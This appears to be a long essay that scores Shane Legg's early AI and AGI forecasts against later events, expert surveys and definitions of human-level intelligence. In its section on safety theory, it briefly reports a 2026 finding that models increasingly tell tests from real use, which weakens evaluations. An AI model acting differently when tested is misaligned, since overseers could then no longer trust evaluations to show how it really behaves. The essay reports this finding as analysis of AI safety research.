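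Legg did worse at predicting what the public would notice. He expected machine learning to grow in importance but stay mostly out of sight, as it then was inside Google and a few financial and pharmaceutical companies. Much of it did stay out of sight, in spam filters, advertising and fraud detection. But Apple put the voice assistant Siri on its phones in 2011, and in March 2016 newspapers around the world reported that AlphaGo, built by Legg's own company, DeepMind, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol.

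Legg had given a better answer earlier, when Despres asked him for his vision of the future in *Interview with Shane Legg*. He compared AI with the internet of 1988 and expected demand for machine-learning skills to become noticeable in the mainstream "around the middle of the next decade". He then expected a boom around 2020 and ten years of rapid progress, possibly after a market correction. The interview is undated, but it probably comes from 2008 or 2009, because Legg refers readers to his thesis and calls the 2010s the next decade.

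That timetable is one of his best short-range forecasts. Technology companies were competing for machine-learning researchers by the mid-2010s. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and the public boom followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It is unclear why Legg then wrote in *The Teenies* that machine learning would stay mostly hidden.

He also told Despres that the risks of advanced AI would start to become practically important after human-level AI arrived, in the mid-2020s. Governments held their first international summit on AI safety before then, in November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England.

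His last AI prediction for the decade was that concern about the dangers would become "less fringe but it won't go mainstream". In 2010 that concern was still far from mainstream. Even Ben Goertzel, Legg's former employer and an adviser to the Singularity Institute, rejected the institute's central argument that anyone who builds advanced AGI without first proving it safe will very probably end the human race. He published his objections that October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*.

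Legg's prediction was right for the decade it covered. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wider audience in 2014. In January 2015, thousands of people, including many AI researchers, signed an open letter that called for research on making AI safe and beneficial. By 2019, several universities and companies had small groups working on the problem, but it had little place in politics or ordinary AI research. That changed in 2023, when the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

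In the LessWrong interview of June 2011, Legg said he thought awareness of AI risk was too low, but warned that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. Something like this later happened to his own company, DeepMind, which Google owned by 2015. In May of that year, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The two men co-founded OpenAI that December. The race that followed was more public than the one Legg feared, and commercial rivalry drove it at least as much as panic.

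Mitchell Porter, a commenter on *The Teenies*, objected to the whole approach. Legg had forecast "a bigger brighter expanded version of the last few years", and Porter replied that every decade brings some big new thing. Legg answered that he was only making predictions where he thought he could. In AI, the new thing was the success of deep neural networks after 2012. Legg had predicted the growth of machine learning, but he gave no indication in the list of how suddenly one family of methods would take over the field.

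His predictions outside AI had mixed results. Phones became full computers and wallets, as he expected. He also expected the United Kingdom and France to drop out of the ten largest economies, but both stayed in the top ten after adjusting for price differences between countries.

### Translation and face recognition

In the comments on the same post, a reader called Roberto suggested that machine translation and face recognition could have a strong impact during the decade. Legg was doubtful. He wrote that computers already did both quite well, but that removing the last few per cent of errors seemed to need a major breakthrough. He guessed that use of both would grow but stay limited to situations where errors did not matter much. He thought that for most tasks, trained people would be cheaper and more accurate until something close to AGI existed.

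He explained his reasoning only for translation, which he said would require a computer to understand the nature of the world. To translate "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" into French, for example, a translator has to decide whether "it" is the trophy, which is masculine in French, or the suitcase, which is feminine. Grammar alone doesn't settle this, so the translator has to know that large objects don't fit into small containers. Other sentences require other facts, with no obvious limit.

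Recognizing faces does not require this kind of knowledge, and Legg was wrong to group the two problems together. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best programs failed to find a matching face in a large collection of photographs about 4% of the time in 2014, but only 0.2% of the time in 2018. The improvement came from neural networks that contained no knowledge of the world beyond faces. By then people were using their faces to unlock their phones and approve payments, and border officials were using the technology at airports. Errors mattered a great deal in some of these uses. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, after a program wrongly matched his photograph.

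The argument about translation has held up much better. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system matched human translators on Chinese news. Other researchers then asked professional translators to compare whole documents instead of single sentences, and the professionals preferred the human versions. Specialised translation programs never caught up with human translators on that test. The large improvement since then has come from general-purpose language models. One of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, beat the specialised systems in most language pairs at the field's main annual competition in 2024.

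This is what we would expect if Legg's argument were right, though it does not prove that translation requires near-AGI. A narrow program that translated almost perfectly would refute him, but none has appeared. His practical forecast was still too cautious, because people began to rely on imperfect translation in hospitals and police stations, where mistakes can be serious.

### The Halloween scenario

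Two months before the 2009 forecast, Legg ended his Birkbeck talk with a slide on what he called the Halloween scenario, set in the early 2020s. In this scenario, the fast desktop computers and powerful learning algorithms he expected by then lead many groups to work on brain-like AGI, and the most promising groups get time on exaflop supercomputers.

The danger lay in the last step. According to Wood, a group might develop an almost human-level algorithm on a petaflop machine and then run it on one a thousand times faster. Superintelligence could then appear suddenly, with unpredictable results. Legg told the audience that there would meanwhile be "no practical theory of Friendly AI". Friendly AI was the Singularity Institute's term for a way of designing AI that would keep people safe however intelligent it became.

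Legg presented this as a warning, not as his central forecast, since the curve rebuilt from his December figures gives only about a 29% chance of AGI by the end of 2023. Parts of it still came true. Exaflop machines arrived on time, in 2022, and researchers had powerful algorithms. Many groups were working on AGI, though few of their designs were especially brain-like.

The sudden jump, in which an almost-human program would become superhuman overnight, did not happen. It required developers to have a nearly human-level algorithm and far larger computers that they weren't yet using. But AI companies were already training their best models on the largest computers they could afford. Training computation grew about fivefold a year, so a thousandfold increase took more than four years. Developers released several generations of models in that time and could see what each one did, though some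 abilities still surprised them.

The safety claim was right. In late 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, said its main line of research had largely failed. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out within four years how to control superintelligent AI, and said it did not yet have a solution. It disbanded the team after ten months.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the same conclusion. In April 2025 Legg and his DeepMind colleagues published a 145-page plan for making AGI safe. It includes training models to behave well, and monitoring and restricting them in case the training fails. A practical theory of the kind Legg described would give good reason to trust the machine itself, though engineers often build in more than one safeguard. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts led by the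 computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use. This makes testing, the main way developers check whether their training worked, less reliable.

By the demanding standard of Wood's summary, there was still no practical theory in late 2026. Training on human ratings makes chatbots far more helpful and less likely to assist with crimes, and researchers can now trace some of what happens inside a model. But these practical methods don't guarantee good behaviour from a system that understands more than its supervisors do.

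The prediction was easy to get right, because hard problems usually remain unsolved and hardly anyone was working on this one in 2009. People disagreed over what to do about it. Wood considered moving researchers from other AGI work to Friendly AI, but thought this would be very hard because so many groups were working independently in different countries. He called it reckless to count on AGI arriving later. Dirk Bruere, a commenter on his blog, replied that people could probably create Friendly AI only after they understood AGI, which might be too late.

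Legg gave much the same answer in the LessWrong interview. He called it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue", since nobody could make a machine safe without knowing how it would work. One reader objected that researchers could study possible AGI designs and check which were safe before building one. This is correct in principle, but the safety research that has most affected real products, such as training on human ratings, developed alongside the models it was meant to control. That favours Legg and Bruere's view.

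In a 2009 post on funding safe AGI, Legg argued that the Singularity Institute's plan for one centrally coordinated, provably correct design was almost certain to fail. He proposed an organisation that would instead back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. Several teams did compete in the following decade, but they had no common parent organisation that could stop one of them.

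### A machine that learns many games

The LessWrong interviewer also asked Legg for a milestone after which he would expect human-level AI within five years. Legg called the question difficult, but thought "we'll be getting close" when a machine could learn "a really wide range of games" from raw perception and transfer understanding from one to another. He did not clearly commit to the five-year figure, which came from the question.

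DeepMind began working towards this milestone almost at once. Its first Atari agent, in 2013, played seven games. In February 2015 Legg and his colleagues described in *Nature* a version that could learn 49. It chose joystick movements using only the screen pixels and the score. In 29 games it reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score.

That satisfied the part about perception, and perhaps the part about range, but not the part about transfer. The researchers used one learning method for all 49 games but trained a new network from scratch on each, so the Atari agent started every game with random movements. A child who has learnt one bat-and-ball game will understand the next within minutes.

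In March 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat a standard human score in all 57 games of the usual Atari test. Like the 2015 agent, it learnt each game separately, and it needed about 78 billion frames, or 41 years of continuous play, to master the skiing game. Neither agent met Legg's conditions for starting the five years, so the prediction can't be judged by what existed in early 2020 or March 2025, five years after each agent appeared. Nothing was close to AGI at the first of those dates.

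Gato learned to play many games with one network, but this did not necessarily help it learn a new one. Its developers left the Atari game *Boxing* out of the training data and then taught it to the network. Earlier training on other tasks did not help, possibly because *Boxing* looked so different from everything else.

DeepMind reported much better evidence of transfer in March 2024. Its agent SIMA saw the screen, used a keyboard and mouse, and followed written instructions in nine commercial video games. The researchers trained versions of SIMA on eight of the games and tested each version on the game left out. On average, these versions did nearly as well on the new game as an agent trained only on that game. But the tasks were short, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map, and SIMA did not play any game from start to finish. It had also learnt from recordings of human players.

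*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* gives a reason to train on an even wider range of tasks. It argues that a single agent trained on games, robots and software together may outperform agents trained on each alone, because the tasks require some of the same skills.

SIMA 2, from November 2025, is the closest match to Legg's milestone among DeepMind's game agents. It uses a Gemini language model to reason about what it sees, and can carry out tasks in games it has not trained on. DeepMind reported that it could apply what it had learnt about mining in one game to harvesting in another. It could also improve at a new game through its own attempts, without more recordings of human play.

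On the most reasonable reading, the machine Legg described appeared gradually between March 2024 and November 2025. The five years therefore end between March 2029 and November 2030, and this prediction remains open. A strict judge could argue that the five years haven't begun, because SIMA 2 plays three-dimensional games in which someone tells it what to do, while Legg's "really wide range" might include games where a player has to discover the aim.

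The milestone has turned out to be a less useful sign of progress than it looked in 2011, because language models learnt from text and could explain the rules of a game long before they could play it well from the screen. SIMA 2 got much of its ability to transfer from using such a model, so it partly reflects earlier progress in language models.

### Scorecard

In the table, "none" means that Legg gave no deadline.

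| Prediction | Made | Due | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An impressive proto-AGI | December 2011 | End of 2019 | Gato in May 2022, without hearing; robots with all four abilities from 2024 | Wrong, by two to four years |
| More and better-funded AGI groups, especially from 2015 | January 2010 | End of 2019 | Google bought DeepMind; OpenAI began in 2015 | Right |
| Small AGIs far below human level | January 2010 | End of 2019 | AlphaZero and other game-playing systems | Right, if "small AGI" is read loosely |
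| Machine learning mostly out of public sight | January 2010 | End of 2019 | Voice assistants and AlphaGo made it famous | Mostly wrong |
| Concern about AI danger less fringe but not mainstream | January 2010 | End of 2019 | Became mainstream in 2023 | Right |
| AI noticed by the mid-2010s, with a boom around 2020 | About 2008 or 2009 | Around 2020 | Public boom from late 2022 | Roughly right |
| Translation and face recognition limited to uses where errors matter little | January 2010 | End of 2019 | Police and border officials used face recognition | Wrong |
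| Near-perfect translation needs something close to AGI | January 2010 | None | General-purpose models overtook specialised ones | Open, with evidence in favour |
| No practical theory of safe AI | October 2009 | Early 2020s | Still none in late 2026 | Right |
| Possible sudden superintelligence on exaflop machines | October 2009 | Early 2020s | Companies scaled up in steps | Did not happen, but he gave it only as a scenario |
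| Close to AGI once a machine learns many games and transfers between them | June 2011 | Five years after the milestone, on the interviewer's terms | SIMA in 2024 and SIMA 2 in 2025 come closest | Open until 2029 or 2030 |

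## How the forecast compared with others and what its record is worth

Legg expected AGI earlier than most people who thought about the question in 2009, including most of those trying to build it, and he was much surer of his dates. His early date could still prove right even if he had no good grounds for his confidence.

### Forecasts of the time

In March 2009, nine months before Legg's post, his former employer Ben Goertzel and two colleagues surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for AGI researchers in Washington. *How Long Till Human-Level AI* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) lists the four milestones they asked about: conversing well enough to pass as a human (the Turing test), solving problems as well as a third grader, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median answers for the Turing test were a 10%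 chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. When participants asked which version of the test to consider, the surveyors suggested an hour-long one, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute test through trickery.

Seventeen of the 21 people were doing AI research, and AI Impacts thinks people at such a conference were probably unusually optimistic about AGI. Even so, Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 in the LessWrong interview, 12 years earlier than their even-odds date.

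Goertzel and his colleagues also asked what would happen if AGI research received $100 billion a year. Most respondents expected little benefit, and several thought so much money would slow the work by drawing scholars into administration. Many believed AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people. AI companies now spend far more than $100 billion a year. Legg's 2009 post did not foresee this spending either, but computing power was half of his case.

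A larger survey followed three years later. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote to 549 people between November 2012 and May 2013 and got 170 replies. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They avoided the terms "AGI" and "human-level" because they thought these would put some people off. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption and name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine.

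The table compares their answers with those from AGI-09, Legg's own from June 2011, and the Oxford conference poll of January 2011. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011), in which the organisers announced the Oxford poll, calls it "a small study of a self selected group".

| Forecast | Replies | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 conference, Turing test | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
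| Oxford conference, human-level AI | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Legg, human-level AI | 1 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, all respondents | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Müller and Bostrom, AGI conference-goers only | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited AI authors only | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

Legg's dates are the earliest in every column. The gap is small at 10% and grows to 15 years or more at 90%. The narrower curve he published in 2009 reaches 90% in 2036, which is earlier than the 50% date for any of these groups.

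Müller and Bostrom also asked which lines of research would contribute most. Cognitive science, which Legg dismissed, came first with 48%, followed by algorithms from neuroscience (42%), artificial neural networks (40%) and faster hardware (37%). Many respondents therefore shared Legg's reasons for optimism, but Müller and Bostrom found no relevant connection between the approaches people favoured and the dates they gave.

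The best-known forecast close to Legg's was Ray Kurzweil's, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) cites it as a prediction that can be checked as worded. In 2002 Kurzweil bet on it publicly against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, and the two agreed on detailed rules for the test. Legg's mean was a year earlier. Unlike Kurzweil, he gave probabilities, but he never wrote rules for judging his forecast.

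Forecasts from outside the group of people interested in AGI were much later. In 2006, at a Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 123 participants voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% chose "more than 50 years", 41% chose "never", and only nine participants chose 25 years or less. Simulating "every aspect" is a hard condition to meet, which may explain some of the pessimism.

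AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* describes a survey of 26 technology experts that William Bainbridge reported in 2005. He asked them when people would have the computing power and scientific knowledge to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". Their median answer was 2085. The curve rebuilt from Legg's mode and mean gives AGI about one chance in 100,000 of arriving later than that. The far tail of a reconstructed curve is too unreliable to take literally, but it shows that Legg gave very little probability to a view that half the panel held.

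### Was he entitled to be so sure?

The surveys support Carl Shulman's objection, made in a comment on *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, that other informed people did not share Legg's 90% confidence that human-level AI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. At AGI-09, the median respondent gave AI only a 50% chance of passing the Turing test by 2040, which implies a chance of less than 50% for Legg's whole range. The answers from Müller and Bostrom's respondents also imply less than 50% for that range.

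Legg replied that hardly anyone else followed neuroscience, AGI design and computing trends together. That would be a good answer if studying all three led people to earlier and firmer dates, but his only evidence for this was a handful of acquaintances. The closest thing to an independent check is the opinions of people who attended AGI conferences in 2009 and 2012, and they did not share his dates. This check is imperfect because nobody asked them how much neuroscience they knew. But counting only the opinions of people who had studied exactly what Legg had would exclude almost everyone who might disagree with him.

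If Legg had responded by giving equal weight to his own curve and to the median answers from AGI-09, with linear interpolation between the dates in those answers, his even-odds date would have moved from the end of 2026 to about 2030. The probability he gave to the 2018 to 2036 range would have dropped from 90% to a little over 60%. Shulman's objection is therefore a strong one against the width of the forecast, but only a slight one against its central date.

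A cautious forecast also has a drawback, because it gives little probability to any single year. Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a 70% range of 10 to 120 years for machines that could do nearly all human jobs. That averages about 0.6% a year. If AGI arrives in 2028, Legg's forecast will have done better, since his rebuilt curve gives that year 6%. Muehlhauser would still have been right to say that the evidence in 2016 supported only very wide ranges. A forecaster who narrows the range without good evidence can still turn out to be right by luck.

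### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala tested the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, using 257 predictions about AI since 1950 that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Ninety-five of these gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

The joke had some truth in it. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage over non-experts, or over forecasters whose predictions had already failed. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Only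 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The conclusion about experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each person reached their prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight options. An expert who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert, as Marcus Hutter, Legg's doctoral supervisor, was. Kurzweil and Jürgen Schmidhuber appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), under the same title, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding between himself and Armstrong about what the data meant.

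Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field. He warned that the data were extremely sparse.

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The clustering remained after the correction, but the claim that experts predict like everyone else no longer held. It remains unknown whether they predict better. The first row is the most relevant to Legg. The mode of his forecast was 16 years after his 2009 post and the mean was 19 years after it, both within the 16-to-25-year band. More than half of the predictions from AGI researchers were about as near as his, so his choice of date can be explained without assuming he had special insight.

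Muehlhauser suggests that people with no real information may choose these dates by what feels reasonable. Ten years feels like the soonest a technology could arrive if nobody knows how to build it, and saying that anything will take more than fifty years feels overconfident. People would therefore keep forecasting dates between ten and fifty years away, whatever the facts.

But a forecaster with this habit would keep moving the date, and Legg did not. Muehlhauser judged from a chart of published forecasts that the median had moved about one year later with every year that passed. Legg says he first chose 2025 in 1999, when it was 26 years away. It was 16 years away in 2009 and 14 at the end of 2011. Keeping the same year as it came closer meant that events could prove him wrong. This counts in his favour, though a date that doesn't move in a decade can also mean that the forecaster has stopped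 learning from new evidence.

Armstrong and Sotala's more lasting contribution is their explanation of why AGI is so hard to forecast. Experts do well when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, but someone who forecasts AGI does it once and waits decades for the result. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", or progress from steady work and money, from insight, whose timing nobody can plan. They criticise forecasters who go straight from brain-sized computers to AI without showing that no new ideas are needed. Legg avoided that mistake by treating the algorithms as a separate problem. But he then gave researchers about ten years to find a substitute for the cortex, which meant predicting when an insight would come.

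### How other forecasters moved

For most of the following decade, surveys showed no sign of experts moving towards Legg's view. A table by AI Impacts lists a 2019 survey of 296 machine-learning researchers with a median even-odds date of 2059, and a 2022 survey with 461 answers and a median of 2060. These surveys used different definitions and asked different people from Müller and Bostrom, so the 20-year difference from their median of 2040 doesn't reliably show how much opinion changed.

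ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the median forecast fell from 2060 in the first to 2047 in the second. The surveyed researchers had also underestimated AI progress. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, researchers in 2022 thought AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

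The largest shift came on Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of its users. In 2020 their median forecast put AGI about 50 years away. By February 2026 they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, though both dates had moved two years later over the previous year. The Metaculus definition of AGI requires some robotic skill, which makes it stricter than a test of office work, but 80,000 Hours points out that an AI could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. Metaculus users also tend to be unusually interested in AI.

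Some forecasters now expect powerful AI about as soon as Legg did. One is the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), dated 10 November 2026, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Legg's rebuilt curve gives a 57% chance of human-level AI, an easier target, by the same date. The group had changed its mind quickly, and its main new evidence was an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one the group later inferred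 from METR's report.

Other well-informed people still give dates about two decades later than Legg's. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions. In April and May 2026 it asked them about an AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date as 2050 and the superforecasters' as 2047.

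Even those dates overstate the panel's confidence, because the forecasters gave them on the assumption that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert thought that 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts give AGI about a 20% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by roughly the late 2050s. If they are right, AGI will probably not arrive within Legg's range by the panel's definition, which is much stricter than his.

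### Todd's scoring

Recent short-range forecasts offer some evidence about which forecasters to believe. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), from October 2026, compares 18 months of AI progress with predictions by several groups and by Todd himself. Todd, a co-founder of the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

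Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it too, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and a reader who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd's own forecasts also mostly underestimated progress. In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

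Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%.

He blames his early errors partly on how he handled the speedup in AI progress in 2024. He could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. That compromise looked reasonable, but the faster trend continued.

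Todd's results weaken the case for the panel's later dates but do not refute them. The panel's members underestimated AI's performance on tests whose results came in within months. However, the panel's definition of AGI is about doing people's jobs, and most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP by now. Forecasters can greatly underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and still be right that replacing nearly all professionals will take decades. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and they covered a short period in which progress happened to accelerate.

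The scoring supports Legg only indirectly, because it does not include a forecast he made. It shows that recent forecasters tended to err in the opposite direction from the one his critics feared in 2009.

### Foresight, luck and borrowed numbers

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who explained in 2020 why larger AI models would keep improving, gives Legg much more direct credit. He followed the forecast from early on and logged its supercomputer prediction on a website for tracking such claims, according to a comment under the 2009 post. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, he recalls reading Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec in the mid-2000s, who argued that enough computing power would lead researchers to the right neural networks. Branwen thought this was "magical thinking", because algorithms seemed to need deep insight. He then watched networks and datasets grow year after year,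 and treated GPT-3 as the decisive test, because a model so much larger than its predecessor should have been unimpressive if scale did not matter. When he saw the results, he concluded that "Legg and Moravec and Kurzweil were right".

Branwen's testimony carries weight because he began as a sceptic and had a clear idea of what would change his mind. It supports Legg's claim that powerful computers would help people find good algorithms. It gives less support to Legg's dates, because the timetable Branwen remembers fits events better than the one Legg published. He recalls Legg predicting a first generalist system around 2019, roughly human-level agents around 2025 and AGI by 2030. Legg did predict a proto-AGI by the end of 2019, but he gave 2025 as the most likely year for AGI itself.

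The three people Branwen names did not make their forecasts independently. He describes Legg as extending the trend with updated numbers from Kurzweil and Moravec, and Legg himself credits Kurzweil's book with persuading him. If all three turn out to be right, that should count as little more than one successful forecast. Muehlhauser raises the same problem for experts generally, since many had probably seen these hardware projections before giving their dates. Tim Tyler commented under Legg's post that their estimates agreed "to the year", but he had the same interests, so his agreement adds little independent support.

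Legg borrowed the hardware argument from Moravec and Kurzweil, which weakens his claim to originality more than his claim to accuracy. He made his own graph of computer speeds and attached probabilities to his dates, rather than simply copying Kurzweil's 2029. He deserves some credit for recognising a good argument that most of the field rejected, but Moravec and Kurzweil deserve more for making it first.

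Luck is a more serious problem. With enough forecasters, somebody will name the right year by chance, and people will remember that forecaster. In Armstrong and Sotala's data, about a third of predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, which for a forecast made in 2009 means 2025 to 2034. Suppose AGI arrives in that period, that a third of forecasters without insight would have named a year in it, and that every forecaster with insight would have done so. Naming the right period then triples the odds that Legg had insight. A reader who initially gave him a one in ten chance of having insight should raise that to one in four, which is still far less than the retellings suggest.

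Legg's fame complicates the objection that his forecast was lucky. People read his old blog posts mainly because he co-founded DeepMind, and many would probably still read them if he had predicted 2015 and been wrong, so the forecast did not have to look accurate to be remembered. But anyone who started an AGI company in 2010 probably believed that AGI was possible within a working lifetime, so it is unsurprising that a successful founder gave an early date. His reasons are better evidence than the date of whether he had insight or luck, and they were good on computing power and much weaker on neuroscience.

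The unresolved outcome limits the record more than luck or borrowing does. On the rebuilt curve, Legg gave human-level AI a 63% chance by the end of 2028, while the median answers at AGI-09 and in Müller and Bostrom's survey imply roughly a quarter. He will have given the outcome about two and a half times as much probability as they did if human-level AI arrives by then, and about half as much if it doesn't, so a miss would hurt his record against theirs nearly as much as a hit would help it.

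Even then, people would need to agree on what had arrived. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary, discusses the *State of AI Report*, whose editors score their own predictions each year. They had predicted that shopping by AI agents would pass 5% of large retailers' online sales. Agents started buying things, but sales stayed below 5%, so the editors recorded a miss. Their last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027", with no definition, and Lee argues that nobody will be able to mark it right or wrong. Legg's forecast of "roughly human level AGI" has the same problem.

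## What counts as human-level AI and whether current systems qualify

Legg's 2009 post gave dates for "roughly human level AGI" but did not define it. He had spent much of his doctorate on defining intelligence, but the measure he devised with Marcus Hutter applies to every possible agent and does not specify a human level. He has since endorsed several other standards, which differ enough that one AI system can meet some of them and fail others.

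### A score across all environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) surveyed definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps both. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head. If they are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes their guess.

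Their formula adds up how well an agent does everywhere:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An agent's intelligence is therefore the sum of its expected rewards across these environments, with simpler ones counting for more.

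Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because they wanted to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as IQ tests do. If a test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the correct answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

Suppose there were only three environments and two agents.

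| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Card game | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Negotiation | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0 | 0.6 |

The specialist scores 0.113 and the all-rounder 0.096, so the specialist counts as more intelligent even though it fails completely at two of the three tasks.

The ranking also depends on the language the programs are written in, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. If the card game takes 3 bits to describe in another language and the maze takes 5, the specialist's score drops to 0.028 while the all-rounder's stays the same, so their order reverses even though neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter expected reasonable languages to give similar lengths, since a short translator can convert programs from one to another. But a translator of only ten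 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that there is no standard reference machine and that the choice of machine can strongly affect the results. For example, a machine like the programming language Lisp would favour agents that are good with lists, while one like Prolog would favour agents that are good with logical rules. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, went further and showed that the measure is "entirely subjective".

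Other critics object to the weighting itself. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need programs longer than 100 bits, but an agent's score comes almost entirely from those that need 100 or fewer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the breadth of the definition but rejects the preference for simplicity as a reason for the weights.

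Nobody can compute the exact score either, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness therefore built an approximate test. They generated random programs in a language with eight basic symbols, used each program as a small environment, and stopped any that ran too long. They reversed the rewards in half of the programs, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average. The test is a workable way to rank simple learning programs, but it can't identify human-level AI, since a person's score on random programs would be a poor guide to how well that person holds a conversation or does a job.

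### The typical person as the standard

In a June 2011 LessWrong interview, Legg called "human level" vague and said it makes a big difference which things a machine is good at, but he did not say which ones mattered. By October 2023 he had an answer. He told Patel that the reference machine was a free parameter and "sort of an unresolved part of the whole problem", and that the natural choice was one that emphasised the environments people live in. Legg and Veness had already suggested in 2011 that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world. Legg then defined AGI without a formula, as a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do.

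Legg's test for AGI has two parts. Developers first give the machine a very broad suite of cognitive tasks with known human scores. If it matches people on all of them, other people look for something that people can typically do and the machine cannot. If they try hard and find nothing, Legg would conclude that AGI has probably arrived. Patel asked whether finishing the video game *Minecraft* or getting full marks on a well-known exam for language models would be enough, and Legg replied that no single achievement would be.

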